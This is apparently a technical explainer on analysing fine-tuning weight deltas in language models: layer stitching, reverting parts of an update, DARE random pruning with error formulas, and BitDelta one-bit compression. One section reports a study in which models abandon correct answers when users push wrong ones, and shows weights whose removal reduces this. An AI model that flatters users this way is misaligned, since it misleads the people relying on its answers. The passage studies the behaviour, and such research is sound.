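### Layer stitching in a coding model

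Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, applied these tests to a model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They trained separate copies of one SFT checkpoint to solve programming problems, using reinforcement learning with either a strict or a loose reward. The strict reward required programs to pass tests with long inputs, while the loose reward checked only shorter inputs. Models trained with the loose reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and those trained with the strict reward wrote more programs that gave wrong answers. Both kinds solved about the same number of hard problems.

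The difference between the strict and loose models was spread almost evenly over the network. Each of layers 2 to 63 held close to 1/64 of the squared weight change, and only layers 0 and 1 held noticeably less. The change within each layer was also spread over many directions, with the ten largest singular values accounting for only 10% to 19% of it.

Zheng and colleagues then built hybrids by taking all layers below a cutpoint from one model and the rest from the other, in both directions. They also swapped blocks from the middle of the network.

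| Layers exchanged | Share of the network | Effect on time-limit failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | Changed by fewer than 6 |
| 48–63 | 25% | Changed by fewer than 6 |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | About half the difference between the models |
| 16–47 | 50% | The full difference, or slightly more |

Swapping layers 16 to 47 between the loose and strict models, in both directions, tests whether the middle and the edges of the network are each sufficient or necessary for the loose behaviour. Putting the loose model's middle layers into the strict model gives the loose behaviour, so the middle is sufficient and the edges are unnecessary. The reverse swap gives the strict behaviour, so the middle is also necessary and the edges are not sufficient.

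The stitching experiment has no random control, but the edge layers provide a partial one. Exchanging layers 0 to 15 had little effect, even though this group has twice as many layers as 24 to 31 and all but its first two changed by similar amounts. The size of the weight change therefore doesn't explain the result. The middle of this network may still be sensitive to almost any change. A random update confined to layers 16 to 47 would test that, though it would probably reduce the number of problems solved, whereas all the hybrids still solved 32.8% to 37.4%.

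The choice of measure was crucial here because even the whole difference between the two models would have looked almost irrelevant if judged by the share of problems solved.

Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so this difference is between two trained models, not between one model before and after training. Changes common to both runs cancel, but seed-specific drift from each run remains. The experiment therefore locates the effect of stricter tests rather than everything reinforcement learning changed.

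The pattern may not carry over to other kinds of training. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the weight changes in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were smallest in the early layers and rose steadily after the midpoint. In the same paper, swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, in either direction, changed benchmark scores only marginally. Small changes in both directions could mean that the update's effect is spread over many blocks, or that the update hardly affects the benchmarks at all. Comparing the complete base and fine-tuned models on the same benchmarks would distinguish these cases.

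### Rolling back the part that does damage

A necessity test can also locate the part of an update that causes a side effect. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The question-answering stage lowered the mathematics score from 66.49 to 59.90. They tried to undo this damage without further training by reverting a small part of that stage's weight changes.

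To choose the part, they scored each feed-forward neuron by three properties:

- how active it was on both mathematics and question answering,
- how much the question-answering stage had changed it,
- how far that change opposed the change made by mathematics training.

The first property matters because training on one task can damage performance on another without changing the same weights. The two tasks had little overlap in the neurons that training changed most, but much more in the neurons that were most active. Of the neurons most active on either task, 51.5% were among the most active on both.

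| Part returned to its earlier values | Budget | Mathematics score | Share of the drop recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Selected neurons | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Selected neurons and attention weights | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| Whole delta of the stage | 100% | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

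The larger rollback removed more than half the damage to mathematics performance and lost only about 7% of the gain in question answering (0.13 of 1.81 points). Much of the harmful change was therefore unnecessary for the new skill, so the rollback separated a side effect fairly directly from the behaviour that training was meant to improve.

The table has no random control for the larger rollback, but a rough calculation gives an estimate. If the damage grew with the square of the delta, rolling back a random 9.8% of the entries would recover about 10% of the damage if the entries acted independently, and about 19% if all the damage came from interactions between them. The measured recovery of 57.4% is far above both estimates.

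The evidence for the smaller rollback is weaker. The same calculation predicts a recovery of 1% to 3% for random neurons, but the measured value was −6.3%, so noise of several percentage points seems likely. Leaving out either the size of the change or its direction cut the recovery from 20.4% to about 10%, while leaving out shared activity cut it only to 18.3%. With single training runs and this much noise, the drop to 18.3% is little evidence of whether shared activity helps.

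Ding and colleagues also derive an interaction term that links this experiment to the example with A and B. Let v be the part of the delta they reverse and r the part they keep. If the mathematics loss has gradient g and constant curvature H around the earlier checkpoint, then

damage from adding v alone = gᵀv + ½vᵀHv,

damage undone by removing v = gᵀv + ½vᵀHv + vᵀHr.

The sufficiency and necessity tests thus give results that differ by vᵀHr, the interaction between the two parts. If this term is negative, each part offsets some of the other's harm, so removing one helps less than its separate effect suggests.

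The curvature changed during the question-answering stage. At the checkpoint before the stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 times as strongly along the selected direction as along a random direction matched layer by layer. By the end of the stage, the curvature was negative along the selected direction and positive along the random one. A calculation at either checkpoint alone could therefore mispredict the effect of the rollback, so determining that effect requires building the hybrid.

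### Matching the random control

The random part in such a test should match the selected part in everything except the property under study. For instance, if the selected entries are unusually large and the random ones are of typical size, a difference in effect may reflect only the difference in size.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied sycophancy as a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one or expresses doubt. They used gradients to select 1,000 weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely while disturbing ordinary answers as little as possible, and set those weights to zero. For a control matched by weight size, they sorted the weights of each matrix into ten equal groups by absolute value and drew as many random weights from each group as the selected set had in that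 group.

| Model | Original | Selected weights set to zero | Matched random weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |

The figures are the share of held-out questions on which the model gave in to the user. The control removes the same number of weights, of the same size and from the same matrices, so these factors can't explain the effect. For a delta, the equivalent control would sort the entries by the size of their change and return random entries to their base values.

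This control is still weak, since 1,000 random weights among billions barely affect the model. A stricter control would use the same gradient method to select weights for an unrelated behaviour. Those weights would also be influential, so the comparison would show whether the effect is specific to sycophancy.

Specificity was limited, because removing the selected weights also made the models less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When a reliable source gave the Llama model the right answer to a question it had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 in the original model but only 2.86 in the pruned one. Scores on most general benchmarks changed little, so a test set without such corrections would not have shown this effect.

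The experiment also doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the sycophancy, because setting a weight in the fine-tuned model to zero removes the weight's original value along with any change from fine-tuning.

### Unfamiliar hybrids, compensation and scaling

One objection to all these experiments is that no training run produced the hybrid model. Its layers may receive activations unlike any they received in training, so a loss of skill may show only that the model is broken.

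The result of removing part of a model can depend heavily on what replaces it. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a small study of one training run, gives an example with internal signals instead of weights. A chess model did part of its reasoning in vectors rather than words. Before reinforcement learning, it made legal moves in 48% of 100 test positions. Replacing the vectors with random noise of typical length left this at 48%, but replacing them with zeros cut it to 1%. Both replacements remove all the vectors' information about the board, so the drop must come from the unfamiliar zeros. An investigator who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model needed that information.

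Returning weights to their base values is a milder intervention than setting them to zero, because the base values come from a working network. The resulting hybrid of base and updated weights can still work poorly, so it is worth testing each hybrid on unrelated tasks. A broken hybrid can easily lose a skill, which makes the removed part look necessary, but it is unlikely to gain one by accident. A positive sufficiency test for a skill is therefore stronger evidence than a positive necessity test. This does not hold for behaviours that damage alone can cause, such as no longer refusing requests.

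Later layers may also compensate for a missing part, in which case the necessity test understates what the part does in the intact model. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to explain the model, but not an error for someone who only wants to delete weights, since the behaviour survives. Reverting neighbouring layers together can expose the compensation, just as removing both redundant parts did in the example with A and B.

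The opposite problem arises when later layers have adapted to the new signals and work badly with the old ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests that late layers are more closely coupled to their neighbours, which would make swaps there harder to interpret.

It can help to compare transplanted weights with transplanted signals, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does for one attention head at an early and a late stage of training. It first copies the head's output from the late model into the early one, then copies the head's weights, so that the head computes its output from the early model's signals. If transplanting the output works but transplanting the weights doesn't, the head depends on changes elsewhere in the network. The transplanted weights did change the early model's behaviour, but the paper claims only partial sufficiency. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*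 (2025) transplants fine-tuned weights only at chosen token positions, which can show where in a sentence the model uses them to retrieve a fact.

Scaling a part is different from removing it. In the two-weight model, multiplying the first entry of (3, −2) by s gives the output (3s − 2)x. Reducing that entry by a third makes the output 0, like the base model's, while removing it gives −2x. When parts are redundant, even removing one completely may change little. The result at one scale therefore doesn't predict the result at another, so it is better to test several. Ding and colleagues' larger rollback mixes scaling and removal because some attention heads share weights. If their method selected only some of the heads in a group, they reversed the same fraction of the change to the shared weights.

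Scaling can also extend a change beyond what training produced. Zheng and colleagues added the full difference between the loose and strict models to the strict model, moving it further away from the loose one. On the 141 problems that both the strict model and the extended model solved, the extended model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. At more extreme settings, the model more often ran out of tokens before producing a usable program. The results show that the direction of the difference affects efficiency, but they don't show which part is responsible, because the whole difference was scaled. Scaling the middle and edge layers separately would combine the two experiments.

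All these tests need a list of candidate parts. An optimizer can instead search for the relevant part by learning a mask. The candidates can also be singular directions rather than blocks of weights. In both cases, the results still need the same checks for redundancy and interaction.

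## Pruning an update at random or by magnitude

Pruning a delta returns some weights to their base values and keeps the rest of the update. It applies the sufficiency test to scattered single entries instead of layers or modules. The entries can be chosen without any training, by keeping either the largest ones or a random sample. Random sampling works very well, but the mathematics of the method doesn't support concluding from this that most of an update is noise.

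### The two procedures

Magnitude trimming keeps the fraction p of the delta's entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. TIES-Merging, a 2023 method by Yadav and colleagues for combining the deltas of several models, starts with this step. It then chooses one sign for each entry, since the sign can differ between deltas, and merges only the values with that sign.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the random method, DARE ("drop and rescale"). It keeps each entry with probability p, whatever its size, and divides the kept entries by p. With p = 0.1, about nine entries in ten become zero and the others become ten times as large. For the delta (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and p = 0.5, trimming gives (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0), while DARE might give (0, −0.2, 0.6, 0).

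In work first released in 2023, Yu and colleagues pruned models that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. Keeping a random 10% of the delta hardly lowered the models' scores. A mathematics model with 70 billion parameters still performed well with 1%, but its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that level. Rescaling was essential, as a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter version showed. When 10% of the entries were kept, the internal features of the pruned and unpruned models had an average cosine above 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it.

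They also hoped pruning would reduce interference between deltas added to the same base model. In a merger of three models, DARE raised four of five benchmark scores by 0.25 to 4.9 points and lowered the fifth by 2 points. This is weak evidence that the dropped entries were drift, because sparse deltas rarely change the same weight and so could interfere less even if every entry mattered.

### Why random dropping works

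DARE replaces each entry Δᵢ with mᵢΔᵢ/p, where mᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected value is p × Δᵢ/p = Δᵢ, so the delta is unchanged on average. Yu and colleagues concluded that each layer's output also stays the same on average. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about the loss in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*. To first order, the loss changes by the gradient times the change in the weights, and random dropping makes the positive and negative contributions cancel.

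These averages are the same for every p, so they can't explain why DARE fails when p is too small. For that we need the spread around the average. DARE changes entry i by (mᵢ/p − 1)Δᵢ, which has mean zero and variance Δᵢ²(1 − p)/p. The changes to different entries are independent, so the cross terms in the Fisher form average to zero, and Shiromani obtains

E[(mΔ/p)ᵀF(mΔ/p)] = ΔᵀFΔ + ((1 − p)/p) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ².

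The last term is the added cost of pruning. Half of it approximates the KL divergence between the pruned model and the fine-tuned one. Dividing by the delta's own KL, ½ΔᵀFΔ, gives the damage relative to everything the update did:

relative damage ≈ (1 − p)/(p ρ_sign),

where ρ_sign is the delta's Fisher form divided by that of the same entries with random signs.

For example, suppose a model adds up 1,000 weights and multiplies the sum by the input x. Fine-tuning raised every weight by 0.001, so the update raises the output by x. All the entries change the output in the same direction, so ρ_sign is 1,000. With p = 0.1, about 100 entries survive and each becomes 0.01, which again raises the output by x on average. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the output has a standard deviation of about 9.5% of x. The mean squared error is therefore 0.9% of x², which matches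 the formula.

In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) bounded the error in a layer's outputs and found the same dependence on p. If cⱼ is a delta entry times its input, the error in one output has variance ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ cⱼ². When p is small, the typical error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√p.

### Testing the formula

Shiromani pruned six released deltas at three keep rates and measured the actual KL divergence. The table shows the results for two of them.

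| Delta | ρ_sign | Keep rate p | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, RLVR | 474 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RLVR | 474 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RLVR | 474 | 1% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 10% | 49% | 53% |

At p = 0.1, the factor (1 − p)/p is 9, so the predicted damages are 9/474 = 1.9% and 9/18.4 = 49%. Across the six deltas, the measured damage was within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction wherever the prediction was below about 50%.

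The formula's largest errors in that range probably arise because it uses the Fisher matrix at the base model, whereas pruning disturbs the fine-tuned model. Pruning the DPO delta of OLMo 2 1B did 1.75 times the predicted damage at every keep rate, and random changes had 1.68 times as much effect on the fine-tuned model as on the base model. For a reasoning model whose delta had 12% of the norm of its weights, pruning did 2.1 times the predicted damage even at p = 0.5.

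The formula stops working once the predicted damage passes about 100%. At that point the pruned model is about as far from the fine-tuned model as the base model is, so DARE has failed anyway. Deltas with a ρ_sign of about 6 or less reach this point by p = 0.1. For the two longest deltas, the damage at p = 0.01 was smaller than predicted.

Solving the formula for p shows that holding the relative damage to a tolerance ε requires a keep rate of 1/(1 + ερ_sign). At a tolerance of 10%, a delta with a ρ_sign of 474 needs about 2% of its entries, one with a ρ_sign of 18.4 needs 35%, and one with a ρ_sign of 3, like that of the Olmo 3 SFT stages, needs 77%.

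Yu and colleagues succeeded with models that also came from SFT, which seems to conflict with that last figure. Most entries of their deltas were smaller than 0.002, and leverage falls as SFT moves the weights further, so these short deltas may have had a much higher ρ_sign. They also measured task scores, which can stay high even when predictions change considerably.

The one case where their pruning failed badly supports this explanation. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. Most entries of WizardCoder's delta from Code Llama are within 0.0002 of zero. The entries of its delta from Llama 2 are often above 0.01, because that delta also includes the extra pretraining. Dropping just 10% of this larger delta reduced the score on a coding benchmark from 63.4 to 0. How much pruning a fine-tuned model tolerates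 therefore depends on which base model the delta is measured from.

### Redundancy and irrelevance

If a delta still produces the behaviour after losing a random 90% of its entries, it is redundant, meaning that many different subsets of its entries can produce the behaviour. That doesn't make the lost entries irrelevant. Suppose we divide such a delta at random into ten equal parts and multiply each part by ten. Each part is a typical DARE sample, so each should produce the behaviour. Keeping one part therefore discards nine others that should also work, so the discarded 90% can't be only noise.

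The thousand-weight model illustrates the same point because it contains no drift, and every entry contributes one-thousandth of the effect. DARE can discard 900 entries and preserve the effect only because it multiplies the other 100 by ten. Without that rescaling, they would produce a tenth of the effect.

The amplification also means a successful DARE sample isn't a part of the original update. At p = 0.1, the pruned delta is about 3.2 times as long as the original, and its cosine similarity with the original is only about 0.32.

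Tang and colleagues showed that the entries DARE drops don't need to be set to zero. They multiplied a random selection of entries by a number k and rescaled the others to keep the average delta unchanged. DARE is the case k = 0. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, some negative values of k, which reverse the sign of the selected entries, also left performance close to that of the fine-tuned model.

The Fisher calculation explains how this is possible. The added error is (1 − k)² times that of DARE, so reversing a random half of the entries and tripling the other half adds the same error as DARE at p = 0.2. The tripled entries compensate for the reversed ones, just as DARE amplifies the entries it keeps to compensate for those it drops. The signs still matter, because giving every entry an independent random sign removes most of the Fisher form of a typical post-training delta.

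This compensation can fail if the selection isn't random. Tang and colleagues used grade-school mathematics to compare three ways of choosing which entries to multiply by k, with k from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Entries multiplied by k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 75.4–76.4% |
| All negative entries | 74.2–76.0% |
| All entries whose product with the loss gradient is negative | 0–26.8% |

In the last row, changing the selected entries by only 10% ruined the model. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the first-order change in the loss, which no longer cancels. That can't be the full explanation, because with k = 1.1 the first-order calculation predicts a lower loss, yet accuracy still fell to 0.15%. A more likely cause is that small changes to billions of entries, all coordinated with the gradient, add up to a large Fisher form, so the change can do harm in either direction.

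Inert drift can make random pruning work worse. In the two-weight model where both inputs equal x, the deltas (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both output x. With p = 0.5, each delta has four equally likely pruned versions.

| Delta | Outputs of the four pruned versions | ρ_sign | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, x, x, 2x | 2 | 50% |
| (3, −2) | 0, 6x, −4x, 2x | 0.077 | 1,300% |

The average output is x in both rows, but random pruning often removes one half of the inert pair (2.5, −2.5) and doubles the other, so the halves no longer cancel. DARE can discard drift without changing the outputs if the drift lies in weights that individually have no effect on them, but drift that depends on cancellation makes the delta less tolerant of pruning. High tolerance to DARE is therefore not evidence that a delta consists mostly of drift.

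How much pruning an update can withstand also depends on the training method. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty that pulled the weights toward their base values. Before pruning, the normal version scored 56.2 and the penalized version scored 59.3. With only 1% of the update kept, they scored 4.3 and 57.2. Both updates had taught the model roughly the same skill, so the skill alone did not determine how many entries an update could lose.

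### Choosing the scale factor

Dividing the survivors by p keeps the average delta right, but a smaller factor can reduce the total error. Suppose we multiply the survivors by s/p instead. DARE has s = 1, and leaving the survivors at their trained values means s = p. If D is the relative damage of ordinary DARE, the same calculation gives

relative damage ≈ (1 − s)² + s²D.

The first term is the error from weakening the update on average, and the second is the error from random selection. The damage is smallest at s = 1/(1 + D), where it equals D/(1 + D).

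| ρ_sign | Keep rate p | Damage without rescaling | Damage with DARE | Best factor | Damage with best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 474 | 10% | 81% | 1.9% | 9.8 | 1.9% |
| 18.4 | 10% | 81% | 49% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 43% | 1 | 30% |

DARE's rescaling factor is nearly ideal when the entries strongly reinforce each other, but it only amplifies the noise when they don't, as in the last row.

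Deng and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment. Their method, DAREx-q, tries several factors smaller than 1/p and keeps the one that scores best on labelled validation data, or the one that changes the model's final outputs least on a single unlabelled batch. With 1% of BERT's delta kept, the best factor was about 56 for the grammar task and 30 for a sentiment task, compared with DARE's 100. Tuning the factor on validation data raised the grammar score from 4.3 to 49.0 and sentiment accuracy from 51.0% to 85.6%. The unpruned scores were 56.2 and 90.3%.

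For MetaMath-7B, a mathematics model, tuning the rescaling factor raised accuracy from 0 to 34.9% when only 1% of the delta was kept, about half of the unpruned model's 65.5%. Some of DARE's failures therefore come from the rescaling factor rather than from dropping entries, so a test of redundancy should try several factors before reporting a failure.

If we prune the LoRA factors B and A separately, keeping each entry with probability p = 0.1, each product of an entry of B and an entry of A survives with a probability of only 1%, and DARE multiplies the surviving products by 100. This may be why Deng and colleagues found that plain DARE reduced a LoRA model's sentiment accuracy from 94.3% to 48.1% when they kept 10% of its LoRA parameters. Tuning the rescaling factor brought accuracy back to 90.3%. Pruning the product BA instead would give each entry of the weight change the intended keep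 rate.

### Random against importance-based pruning

Importance-based methods score every entry and keep the highest-scoring ones. Deng and colleagues tested magnitude trimming and a version of Wanda that scores delta entries instead of whole weights. They didn't rescale the entries that either method kept. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics for four 7-billion-parameter models.

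| Model | Share kept | Full delta | Magnitude | Wanda | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 5% | 58.3% | 15.2% | 18.2% | 37.3% |
| MetaMath | 5% | 65.5% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 58.2% |
| WizardMath | 5% | 54.9% | 12.0% | 21.5% | 47.1% |
| MetaMath-llema | 70% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| MetaMath-llema | 50% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 0% |

DARE did far better on the first three models and failed completely on the fourth. The next table helps explain why by showing how much of the total the largest entries in a delta account for, assuming that the entries follow a bell curve.

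| Largest entries kept | Share of the summed absolute values | Share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 93% |
| 30% | 58% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% | 44% |
| 5% | 15% | 28% |

If the entries reinforce each other and each contributes in proportion to its size, the largest 5% supply only 15% of the effect. A random 5% supply even less at their trained values, but DARE multiplies them by 20, which restores the full update's effect on average. That probably explains the first three rows of the accuracy table.

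MetaMath-llema's delta includes the changes from training on a large collection of mathematical text, and its average entry is 24 times as large as MetaMath's. DARE's error grows with the square of the entries, so if the two models are equally sensitive, its absolute error at a given keep rate is more than 500 times as large for MetaMath-llema. Magnitude trimming that keeps 70% of the entries removes only about 1.5% of the delta's squared length. Pruning by importance scores therefore has the advantage over DARE's random pruning when a delta is large and the pruning is moderate.

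Importance-based pruning can also beat DARE on a small delta when DARE's rescaling factor is far from ideal. When only 1% of the delta was kept in RoBERTa, a BERT variant, sentiment accuracy was 68.0% with magnitude trimming, 76.2% with Wanda and 51.8% with DARE. Random pruning with a tuned factor reached 86.6%. On the other three tasks that Deng and colleagues tested with RoBERTa, DARE beat both importance methods even without tuning.

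These comparisons somewhat favour random pruning over the importance methods, because only random pruning is rescaled. Yu and colleagues tried dividing the survivors of magnitude trimming by p, and the result was much worse. With 30% of the entries kept, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 46.7% to 0.4%. But 1/p is too large a factor for these entries. Under the bell-curve assumption, the largest 30% already supply 58% of the effect, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the update nearly twice as strong as the original, while a factor of about 1.7 would match it. A fair comparison would tune the factor for both kinds of pruning.

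A compromise is to keep large entries more often than small ones. DELLA-Merging, which Tang and colleagues describe as a variant of DARE, ranks entries by size and drops the lower-ranked ones more often. If we keep entry i with probability pᵢ and divide it by pᵢ, the average delta is unchanged and the added Fisher penalty becomes Σᵢ ((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ². For a fixed expected number of kept entries, the penalty is smallest when pᵢ is proportional to √Fᵢᵢ |Δᵢ|, as long as no probability exceeds 1. With normally distributed entries, equal sensitivities and an average keep rate of 10%, this choice lowers the penalty by about 40% compared with DARE. The reduction would be larger for deltas with a few very large entries.

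### Pruning results that would point to drift

To find drift by pruning, an investigator needs a fixed subset of the update's entries that produces the behaviour at its trained values and does so better than comparable random subsets. The test for such a subset has four steps.

1. Choose the subset with a stated rule, using only the selection data.
2. Add it to the base model without rescaling.
3. Do the same with many random subsets that match it in number of entries and squared length within each matrix.
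4. Compare them all with the full delta on held-out inputs.

If the chosen subset reproduces the behaviour on the tested inputs and the random subsets don't, the choice of entries matters, and the behaviour doesn't need the remaining entries on those inputs. If the random subsets do equally well without rescaling, most of the delta is still unnecessary, but the selection rule is no better than random choice. The discarded entries may still change the model's outputs on other inputs or contain a second copy of the behaviour. Adding only those entries to the base model would reveal such a copy.

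Comparing random and magnitude pruning can be misleading if only the number of entries removed is matched. Deng and colleagues also pruned MetaMath-llema at random without rescaling. With 70% of the entries kept, accuracy was 6.5%, compared with 61.0% for magnitude trimming. However, the random control removed a much larger change, since a random 30% of entries holds about 30% of the squared length, while the smallest 30% hold only 1.5% if the entries follow a bell curve. The accuracy gap therefore isn't strong evidence that the smallest 30% are drift.

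Relative to their squared length, however, small entries seem to matter about as much as large ones. Removing the smallest half of the entries, which hold about 7% of the squared length, reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 47.5%. Removing a random tenth, which holds about 10%, reduced it to 52.5%. This is a rough estimate that depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the five-point difference between the two results could be noise.

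Shiromani's measurements of the OLMo 2 1B DPO delta also suggest that small entries contribute. In the released files, 52% of the entries are non-zero. Shiromani set to zero every entry smaller than four bf16 rounding steps of its base weight, which left 12%. This is close to magnitude trimming, except that the threshold is higher for larger weights.

The remaining entries had 24% of the squared length and about 25% of the Fisher form. If the removed entries had been inert, the Fisher form would have stayed the same and the leverage would have risen from 1,449 to about 6,000, but it rose only to 1,483. The removed entries therefore accounted for a substantial part of the update's effect on predictions.

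The larger entries were still a better choice than a random sample. Keeping the same number of non-zero entries at random, without rescaling, would have lowered the leverage to about 340. An entry's size is therefore somewhat informative about its effect, but the entries outside a subset can still matter even when that subset does better than a random one.

Training can make the size of an entry a better guide to its importance. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the grammar task with a penalty on the summed absolute values of the delta, which encourages a few large entries and many near zero. When only the largest 10% of entries were kept, the model scored 50.8, compared with 24.9 after ordinary training. With all entries kept, it scored 60.2 with the penalty and 62.1 without it. An investigator who controls the training can therefore produce a compact update, but pruning that new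 update doesn't identify the drift in the original one.

Deng and colleagues found a small group of important delta entries in MetaMath-llema by looking at activations instead of the size of the changes. One internal dimension had unusually large activations in the fine-tuned model but not in Llama 2. Removing the delta entries for this dimension reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 48.0%. Doing the same for two dimensions that already had large activations in Llama 2 gave 62.5% and 65.5%. This comparison roughly matches the number of entries removed but not the size of their changes, so it is good evidence that the first group matters to the model's accuracy but weaker evidence that the activations explain why.

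## Reducing an update to one bit per weight

Random pruning discards most of a delta's entries. Another way to test what a delta needs is to keep the sign of every entry but discard its size, so that each weight in a matrix moves up or down by the same amount. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *BitDelta* that fine-tuned language models often keep most of their skills after this change. They wanted one server to hold a single base model and many small deltas. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method replaces a 13.48 GB copy of the fine-tuned model with a 1.24 GB delta.

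### The method

1. For each weight matrix, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights.
2. Replace every entry of this delta with its sign, +1 or −1.
3. Multiply all the signs in the matrix by one scale α, the mean absolute value of the original entries.
4. Adjust the scales, with the signs fixed, until the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model on some sample text.

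The delta (3, −1, 2, −2) has a mean absolute value of 2, so its one-bit version is (2, −2, 2, −2). The errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 2, compared with 18 for the original delta, so the error is 11% of the squared length. The mean is the best single scale by this measure, and with it

error share = 1 − (mean |Δᵢ|)² / mean(Δᵢ²).

If the entries are normally distributed, the error share is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, and the cosine between the one-bit delta and the original is about 0.80. A delta with a few very large entries has a higher error share.

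Liu and colleagues apply the method only to the matrices inside the network's blocks, not to the token embeddings or the output layer. One bit for each of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in the blocks takes about 0.8 GB, and the remaining third or so of the 1.24 GB presumably holds the uncompressed layers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the exact changes in those layers matter.

### Results before and after tuning the scales

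The table shows the results for the Llama 2 chat models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Fine-tuned | One bit, untuned | One bit, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 | 20.24 |
| 7B | MT-Bench | – | 6.56 | 6.31 | 6.47 |
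| 13B | TruthfulQA | 36.90 | 43.95 | 41.70 | 43.47 |
| 13B | GSM8K | 22.74 | 33.13 | 33.36 | 31.92 |
| 13B | MT-Bench | – | 6.98 | 7.06 | 6.95 |
| 70B | TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 52.69 | 47.61 | 42.38 | 48.82 |
| 70B | MT-Bench | – | 7.12 | 6.85 | 7.06 |

On TruthfulQA, the untuned version kept 34% of the gain from fine-tuning in the 7B model and 68% in the 13B model. Tuning raised both figures to more than 90%. The mathematics results are less regular, but differences of one or two points could be noise on a test of GSM8K's size.

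The untuned 70B model scored below both the base and the fine-tuned model on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Tuning restored most of the lost performance, although it can change only one number per matrix, or about 560 in a network with 80 blocks of seven matrices. The untuned model therefore failed mainly because some matrices had the wrong overall strength, and it could recover without the exact sizes of the individual changes.

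The tuned copies also reproduce the side effects of fine-tuning. Xwin-LM-70B, another model built on Llama 2, scores 40.33 on GSM8K, well below the base model's 52.69. Its one-bit version scores 50.64 before tuning and 40.18 after. The tuned version is the more faithful copy, even though it is less accurate.

One-bit storage did worse on OpenChat 3.5, a model built on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning had raised its GSM8K score from 37.76 to 68.84, and the one-bit version scored about 57.7 both before and after tuning, keeping 64% of the gain. Since this was one of the largest gains in the study, tests on models that fine-tuning changed only slightly may make the method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues similarly put less weight on benchmarks where the base model already does well, because a delta of zero would get a good score there.

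Applying the method again to the error left by the first pass stores the delta more precisely. For normally distributed entries, a second bit reduces the error from 36% to about 13% of the delta's squared length. With Vicuna-7B, another Llama 2 fine-tune, the added precision made almost no difference to benchmark scores. The TruthfulQA score was 49.97 with one bit, 49.69 with two and 50.15 with eight, compared with 50.36 for the fine-tuned model. For this delta and these benchmarks, the extra bits seem unnecessary.

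### Tuning makes the test depend on data

Liu and colleagues tune the scales on 800 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. They minimize the squared difference between the two models' scores for the possible next tokens. This objective also penalizes raising every score by the same amount, even though that doesn't change the predictions.

The first three steps of the method use only the weights, but tuning also uses the fine-tuned model's behaviour on the chosen text. Suppose one matrix's delta affects only how the model refuses requests, and the text contains no requests to refuse. Changing that matrix's scale would hardly affect the objective, so tuning could leave the scale at a poor value or move it to compensate for small errors in other matrices. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the signs can't preserve the refusal behaviour, when the poorly chosen scale caused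 the failure.

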